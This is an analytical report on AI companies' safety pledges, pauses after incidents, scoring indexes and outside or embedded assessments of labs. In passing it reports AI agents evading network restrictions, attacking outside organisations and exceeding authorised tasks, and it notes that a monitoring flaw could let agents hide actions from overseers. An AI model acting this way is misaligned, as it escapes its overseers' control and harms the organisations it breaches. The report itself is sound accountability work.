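The pledge had some effect before then. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, and it says the policy led it to develop them. By its own account, the burden on the company was reasonable. The record therefore shows that Anthropic met the requirement when the burden was manageable, but not what it would have done if the only way to comply had been to stop.

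### Similar clauses at other developers

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited conditions about competitors. Its reviewers wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the institute's grades with care, but anyone can check the wording of the policies.

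OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's test, in its framework of the same month, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability that competitors' models already offered might not count.

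OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would let the least careful company set the standard. If that company's safeguards stop 10 per cent of attacks, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with safeguards that stop 15 per cent. The requirement about overall risk is a stronger limit, although OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement.

### What developers gave up in 2026

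Delaying a model's release is expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

Developers accepted such delays in 2026. In April, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defences first.

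Other delays followed incidents. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

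A wider pause followed in late September and covered most training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

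Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses probably reduced danger, whatever the companies' motives. They are weaker evidence of commitment because an incident changes the costs. If public anger after an attack raises x in the model from 20 to 120, pausing costs both the sincere and the insincere firm less than carrying on. Both then pause, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

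OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat more informative. The reported reason was a test result, and the news came from a newspaper, so the decision is less likely to have been a publicity exercise. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back a model that went beyond its instructions, particularly after the events of the summer.

Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview is better evidence that it will accept a cost in advance, because the company acted on what the model could do in tests. But the policy did not require this decision, since version 3.1, which was in force by then, has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The decision may therefore reveal something about Anthropic's priorities, but it doesn't show that the company keeps its promises when doing so is costly.

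OpenAI came closer to such a test in August. Its 2025 framework called for halting further development of a model at the "critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out GPT-6 Astra reaching that level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI seems to have acted on its framework at some sacrifice, but the announcement came less than a month after it had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the scandal.

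An observer can learn more from a pause by asking a few questions:

- Did a published promise require it?
- Did it start before the public knew of any harm?
- Did competitors keep training in the meantime?
- What had to happen before work could resume?

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders could check a list of safeguards, or the result of a test that the company had named when the pause began, but they can't check the company's confidence.

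### Rules for changing a promise

Companies need to be able to correct bad rules, and a ban on amendments would prevent that. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that short deadlines led to rushed work. Readers can judge that explanation for themselves because the company published both the lapse and the change.

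According to Gallagher, one of the main gaps in current AI law is that nothing stops companies from weakening their commitments. A company could limit its own ability to do so by adopting four rules for amendments.

A company that wants to weaken or drop a promise should give notice, and the old promise should stay in force until the notice period ends. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect, so the public had no time to object beforehand. Notice also makes dropping a promise more expensive. If a promise requires a six-month pause, a firm that must pause for a 90-day notice period before dropping it still bears about half the cost.

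A company that changes a commitment should identify the clause it is changing and explain what the old wording would have required of the models it is now training, so that readers can check its reasons. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that very few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. That may be correct, but readers would want to know whether the company could have met the original standard.

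Companies should keep earlier versions of their policies available and mark what changed. Anthropic does this better than many companies. Its website has every version of the policy, along with dated explanations. It has marked-up comparisons for several minor updates but none for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite.

The hardest rule to design is one that requires an outside body to consent to changes in a company's commitments. At Anthropic, the board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust can't refuse them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. If the trust also had to approve amendments, it could block a change that the company wanted for commercial reasons, provided that it was truly independent. A regulator or an external assessor could hold the same power.

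A company should need consent only for changes that weaken a promise, so that it can strengthen its safeguards immediately. But the company is badly placed to decide which changes weaken a promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy left unclear whether a "highly capable" model had to double researchers' productivity or the overall rate of AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the overall rate and described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. As Anthropic notes, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. The chosen standard is therefore likely to be harder to meet, and the promises to delay may apply later than some readers had expected.

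Companies could object that an outside veto would force them to stay paused while a careless competitor pulls ahead. One answer is to write an exception for this situation into the promise from the start and let the outside body decide when it applies. Some companies would respond to stricter rules by promising less, but their refusal to promise would be more informative than a pledge they could rewrite in a day.

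## How rubrics and indexes score what firms have done

A customer choosing between AI suppliers can't study every policy, budget and test result relevant to their promises, so researchers and campaign groups publish scores. They turn promises or standards into questions, look for evidence and add up the answers. The choices they make in doing this can raise or lower a company's score even if its conduct stays the same.

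### From a promise to a number

Assessors usually work through six steps:

- They choose what to judge, which may be the companies' own promises or standards that the assessors think companies should meet.
- They break this down into indicators.
- They gather evidence from documents, questionnaires or tests of their own.
- They score each company on each indicator.
- They decide how much each indicator counts.
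- They publish the totals, with or without their reasons.

Wang and colleagues did this for the 2023 White House commitments, which sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 decisions in all. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports. They started with each company's main documents, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find others, which they read themselves.

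Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is less agreement than it sounds, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, so a lead of one or two indicators, each worth 3.3 percentage points, means little.

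### Scoring one indicator

The companies promised to detect insider threats, such as theft by employees, with a "robust" programme that matched the protection of their trade secrets. Wang and colleagues turned this into a simpler criterion, that the company has such a programme for its models or AI services. They scored four of the companies as follows:

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
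|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme | 1 |
| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Salesforce | It offers insider threat detection as a service, but doesn't clearly say that it protects its own AI this way | 0 |
| Palantir | It doesn't develop frontier models, as far as the researchers know, so it passes by default | 1 |

Anthropic was the only company to earn the point with evidence. The researchers gave OpenAI a zero and listed beside it an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The title suggests that OpenAI was at least building a programme, but OpenAI could earn the point only through its own publications.

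The criterion drops the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because outsiders could rarely check either. A pass therefore shows that a programme exists but not that it works. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that security assessments placed both companies at or below the third of RAND's five levels of protection for model weights. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders. It may therefore be badly protected even if it kept its promise to run a programme.

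### What the sixteen companies scored

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent. Anthropic followed with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 52 per cent in the published abstract and 53 per cent in another version of the paper.

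The companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17 per cent according to the abstract. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. None earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the fund's description covered only AI's capabilities, while the commitment also mentions AI's nature, limitations and impact.

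A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, since a company might have done the same without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Some of this gap comes from the rubric, because membership alone could earn a company two points for sharing information. Those two points account for 6.7 of the 34 percentage points. The rest may reflect better practice, but large developers also publish more about themselves.

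### When a company hasn't published the evidence

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough public evidence for a one. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, that it did the work without telling anyone, or that it published too few details. Salesforce, for example, scored zero for internal red-teaming even though it had carried out 19 exercises, because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

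Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly on them. The researchers accept this but argue that companies that made such prominent promises should be ready to show what they did about them. A company can also raise its score by publishing more. The researchers acknowledge that full disclosure of how model weights are secured could help thieves. Even so, each of the three indicators on that subject was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

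This rule makes a low score harder to interpret than a high one. If the researchers judged their evidence correctly, OpenAI met between 25 and 30 of the indicators, while Apple met between 4 and 30. Apple's score of 13 per cent could mean that it did very little or that it published very little.

Some points were not hard to earn, because the researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

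A fairer rubric would allow "yes", "no" and "undisclosed" as answers, and report the number of undisclosed answers separately. Readers can sort some of the scores this way themselves, because Wang and colleagues published a justification for each one. Assessors can also ask the companies. MIT Technology Review did so a year after the first seven signed, and six replied, but only briefly.

### When a promise doesn't apply

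Wang and colleagues generally gave companies the points by default for commitments that didn't apply to them, such as protecting models from theft when they made none, or watermarking images when their models didn't produce any. This raised the average for marking AI-generated sound and images to 92 per cent. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, and the average among those that did was about 84 per cent.

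Default points also seem to explain why the paper contains two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the main text. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir scores zero on all three indicators and 22.9 per cent if it passes all three by default. Leaving Palantir out would give 18 per cent.

Palantir's score changes much more. It has 14 points in the detailed results, or 47 per cent, but seven of them are default passes on indicators that didn't apply to it. On the 23 that did, it earned seven points, or 30 per cent. Leaving out indicators that don't apply seems best, because a company shouldn't get credit for keeping a promise it had no way to break.

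Assessors can also change a promise by splitting it into separate indicators. The companies promised either to reward people who report weaknesses in AI systems or to include AI systems in an existing reward scheme. The rubric has one indicator for each option, so five companies, including Google and Meta, that did one of the two scored 50 per cent for a promise they had arguably kept in full. Giving full marks for either option would raise the average for this commitment from 34 to 50 per cent.

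### Sending companies a test report

A company can advertise an address for reporting weaknesses but never read the reports. In February 2024, a researcher examined how companies that had made voluntary commitments to the American and British governments handled such reports, sent them test reports, and scored each company out of 20.

A company could have scored 17, enough for the top five, just by listing an email address and replying to messages, but most scored lower. They handled ordinary cybersecurity reports better than reports about the behaviour of AI models. Every company's press office, by contrast, was easy to find and had a simple email address.

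The results look very different from the scores that Wang and colleagues gave for rewarding people who report weaknesses:

| Company | Handling of reports, February 2024 | Rewards for reports, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 out of 20 | 50% |
| Nvidia | 20 out of 20 | 0% |
| Anthropic | 13 out of 20 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 12 out of 20 | 100% |
| Stability AI | 1 out of 20 | 0% |

The two assessments took place ten months apart and measured different things, so neither disproves the other. How much a company pays for reports of flaws doesn't determine how quickly it answers them. Someone who has just discovered a dangerous flaw probably cares more about reaching a person who can fix it than about the reward. Judging how easy that is from the reward schemes alone would have ranked Nvidia last.

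This kind of test works only when an outsider can prompt the company to act on its promise. If a company promises a right of appeal to a human, for example, an assessor could lodge an appeal and see who replies. The test can't show whether a company limits access to its model weights. A single round of messages may also fall in an unusually good or bad week for the company, so assessors should repeat the test.

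### The AI Safety Index

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade companies against what the institute calls absolute performance standards, so a company can get a poor grade without breaking any of its commitments.

The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including work reportedly linked to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that even such a use would not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human still made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic kept its commitments, but the reviewers could still object to the work.

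The summer 2026 edition, which appears to be the latest as of early December, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gives seven reviewers evidence from public sources and a questionnaire it sends to the companies. The reviewers grade each domain from A to F and decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence counts. The institute then averages their grades and keeps individual grades confidential.

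Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, which the institute reports as a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Letter grades can make a small change look important. OpenAI's grade from the Future of Life Institute dropped from a C+ to a C after the winter 2025 edition, but its score fell only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's score fell 0.52 in the same period, which is harder to dismiss. The institute also added two indicators on current harms between the editions, so some changes in score may reflect the new indicators rather than changes in what the firms did.

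Missing evidence affects this index as well. Axios reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire, and these companies hold the bottom four places. They may have scored low because they are less careful than the others, or because they gave the reviewers less evidence of good practice.

The White House study doesn't measure how a company's models behave. The Future of Life Institute's index combines benchmark results with evidence on subjects such as governance and transparency. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions buyers that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures only how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A model could do well on that index even if its developer had broken every promise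 about governance.

### How much the weights matter

Readers can't reconstruct the reviewers' weights, but they can test how much the balance between the six domains matters. The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter for each company in each domain and the number each letter stands for. Anthropic's grades are as follows:

| Domain | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
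| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

With the six domains weighted equally, Anthropic's score is 15.3 / 6, or 2.55. Someone who worries most about human extinction might give existential safety half the weight and each of the other domains a tenth. Anthropic's score would then be 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 14.0, or 2.05. Someone more concerned about the harm AI does today might instead give half the weight to current harms.

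| Company | Published score | Equal weights | Half for existential safety | Half for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.09 |

The top three stay in the same order throughout. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where both it and Anthropic have a C+, but that domain would probably have to count for more than half of the total to put OpenAI first. The weights matter more further down the ranking, where two Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, overtake Meta if current harms count for half of the total.

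Every equal-weight average is lower than the published score, but rounding could explain this even if the reviewers used equal weights. The institute seems to round scores down when it turns them into letters, since Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although a B- is worth 2.7. Converting the letters back into numbers therefore loses part of each score. Rounding could also explain why Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai under equal weights, because their published scores differ by only 0.01.

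The institute's materials are unclear about the best grade in existential safety. Its web page and the text of its two-page summary say that no company exceeds a C-, which suggests that at least one earned a C-, but the summary's scorecard shows no grade above a D+. If Anthropic had earned a C-, its score with half the weight on existential safety would be 2.25 instead of 2.05.

Even a simple count of yes answers can give some commitments more weight than others. Wang and colleagues treated all 30 indicators equally, but they divided the commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on rewards into two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If every commitment counts equally, Google falls from 77 to 72 per cent, and Microsoft overtakes it with 74.

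### Whether the reviewers are impartial

The institute is responsible for the panel, so critics can reasonably ask whether the institute favours people who share its views. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, founded the organisation Evitable and calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

Most of the seven are academics, however, and they include specialists in machine learning and in international governance. It would be hard to find experts on AI risk who had no opinion about the companies. If one reviewer marked every company a full grade too low, every average would fall by about 0.14 and the ranking would stay the same. Favouritism towards one company would be more serious, and nobody outside the institute can check for it while the individual grades are confidential.

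If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one of them could have raised Anthropic's overall grade from a C+ to a B- by marking it one step higher in each. The institute could publish each reviewer's grades without names, so readers could see how much the reviewers disagreed.

The institute is also an advocate. Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* announces the results of its "Keep the Future Human" contest alongside the winter index, and the institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Its concerns may have influenced the choice of domains. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would have averaged 2.80 across the other five, a B-, and news reports could not have said that no company did better than a C+.

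It is still fair to include existential safety, because several of the companies have published frameworks for preventing catastrophes and can be judged on how well prepared they are. A reader who thinks the danger is remote can ignore that domain without changing the order of the top three.

Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places, as did Stelling and colleagues when they scored safety frameworks for SaferAI. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three assessments rely heavily on published documents, so they may share a bias towards companies that publish a lot.

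### Writing for the rubric

Once companies know what assessors look for, they can raise their scores by publishing documents, without changing how they work. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". For DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, these include publishing a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, both of which a law firm could draft.

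Publishing such documents is still useful because a whistleblowing policy gives employees a text to cite if managers retaliate, and people can compare a published framework with what the company later does. Scoring may also persuade companies to disclose more. In the press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) reports that five leading companies answered the index's questionnaire for the first time.

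Some evidence from outside AI suggests that indexes help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The researcher reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. That information is useful even if companies respond mainly by rewriting their policies, but the finding doesn't show that they treated users any better.

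Companies also score themselves, usually more generously. Meta claimed to have met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information shared beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it has done, but did not endorse the page's claims. Such a page makes an assessor's work easier, but the assessor still has to check the evidence behind it.

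A rubric is harder to satisfy with paperwork if it scores how a company has used a policy. The White House Accord of September 2026 would be a good test of this approach. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists four commitments in the accord, including one to appoint an independent board committee that receives reports from internal and outside assessors.

If an indicator covers only whether the committee exists, a company could satisfy it by announcing the committee's members. An indicator that covers when the committee last received an outside assessor's report, and what the company changed as a result, would be much harder to satisfy. With six companies and four commitments, assessors would have 24 cases to investigate, so they would have time to ask for minutes and talk to committee members.

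## What must be disclosed, and who checks it

Assessors who score companies from public documents have to take much of what they read on trust. If a company reports that it tested a model for six weeks, they can't tell whether it did. They need someone with no stake in the result to examine the evidence.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that publishing ethical principles was not enough, and that developers should make verifiable claims. A verifiable claim is one that could turn out to be false, and that evidence or argument can make more or less likely. Verification in this sense doesn't require proof. For example, an auditor who didn't watch a company's tests can become much more confident that they took place by inspecting a sample of the records.

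"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report, makes suggestions that include outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents, logs of how a system was built, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. That measurement could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's promise to dedicate a fifth of its compute to safety research. An auditor bound to secrecy could have compared the company's computing logs with the promise and published a single percentage. Competitors would have learned very little from it.

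Auditors are most useful when a company has good reason to keep the evidence private. Without them, outsiders must rely on the company's assessment of itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, described this problem in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

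### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, tracks disclosure with 100 yes-or-no indicators. They cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. The large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the compute used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

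The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the researchers had changed the indicators and were assessing Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The rise in 2024 should also be read with caution, because developers gave the researchers previously unpublished information for that edition, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If all of it had earned points, the average without it would have been about 41, close to the figures for 2023 and 2025. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from researchers asking for information. That is encouraging evidence for using questionnaires, but it also suggests that companies volunteer less than the 2024 average implies.

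The researchers don't audit what companies publish, so IBM's 95 makes it unusually open but doesn't establish that its figures are right.

### Five conditions for a meaningful check

The value of an outside assessment depends on the terms on which the company lets the assessor in. Five questions cover most of them:

- Who picks and pays the assessor? One that hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle.
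- What may it see? A company can pass a test on the finished model while its training records show that an earlier version tried to evade monitoring.
- Whom may it interview? Employees can point to problems that an outsider wouldn't know to look for.
- Who sets the scope? A thorough study of a safe subject reveals nothing about a dangerous one.
- May it publish without the company's consent? If not, the public may only hear the good news.

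The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions than a judgement about whether an AI system is deceptive.

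AI developers could copy part of the system. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that they pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first contributors. Assessors would then depend less on any single company. But the forum belongs to the developers, so someone else would have to choose the assessors to keep the industry from hiring its own.

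Deciding what to publish is harder, because assessors will often see material that would help thieves or competitors. A reasonable compromise is to let the company redact secrets and let the assessor report that it did so. When METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had assessed its gpt-oss models, OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR (2025) disclosed the removal and said its conclusions hadn't changed.

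Companies may also ask for a delay before findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems assessors find. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is much harder to defend when the finding is that managers skipped a required test, since nobody can fix that afterwards.

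### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to admit teams of such assessors, give them "employee-like access" and let them verify that the companies followed their safety practices and commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

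OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who had to use OpenAI's devices on its premises. They still found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified its claim to have patched the flaws in its production safeguards. Even a short, closely supervised visit can therefore turn up serious problems, but little of what it finds may reach anyone outside the company and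 the evaluators.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
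| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms are best documented for Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, particularly as companies fear that assessors will pass secrets to rivals. But the same power could keep out a harsh critic, so it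 would help if assessors reported how many people the company had turned away.

Goodfire is the least like an outside check. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that mainly helps the company's researchers debug their training runs is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

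All four will see more than outsiders usually do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Each assessor's access depends on its task. Transluce will be able to read the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. It can also ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

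Interviews are more restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

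Apollo's attestation rule also limits how it can use interviews. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also prevent Apollo from reporting real events that left no record.

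OpenAI also negotiated narrower subjects than some assessors wanted. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader assessment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. More seriously, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job of the assessors Amodei described.

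The restriction on Transluce's results could matter a great deal, because a developer may use a new model for months to write code and run experiments before releasing it, or never release it. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its supervisors, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive an unredacted report, but it couldn't tell the public.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

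OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

That may be true of particular systems, but it isn't what Altman promised. OpenAI's own employees can usually speak to colleagues without notifying management, and they stay longer than six weeks, though OpenAI could argue that they can't see everything either. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Because Transluce has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, that admission is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints.

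OpenAI can still keep the pledge. It and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. The November terms will look like a cautious start if OpenAI lets the later assessors read internal messages, interview whom they like and check compliance with its safety framework, but Korbak's reading will be hard to dispute if it offers much the same terms again.

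### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broad access to information on a single subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR received internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR's staff mostly judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown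 Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

His argument is plausible, though he acknowledged that it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. Readers then trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, but they still can't examine the reasoning themselves. A second assessor with the same access could reduce this problem without publishing any secrets.

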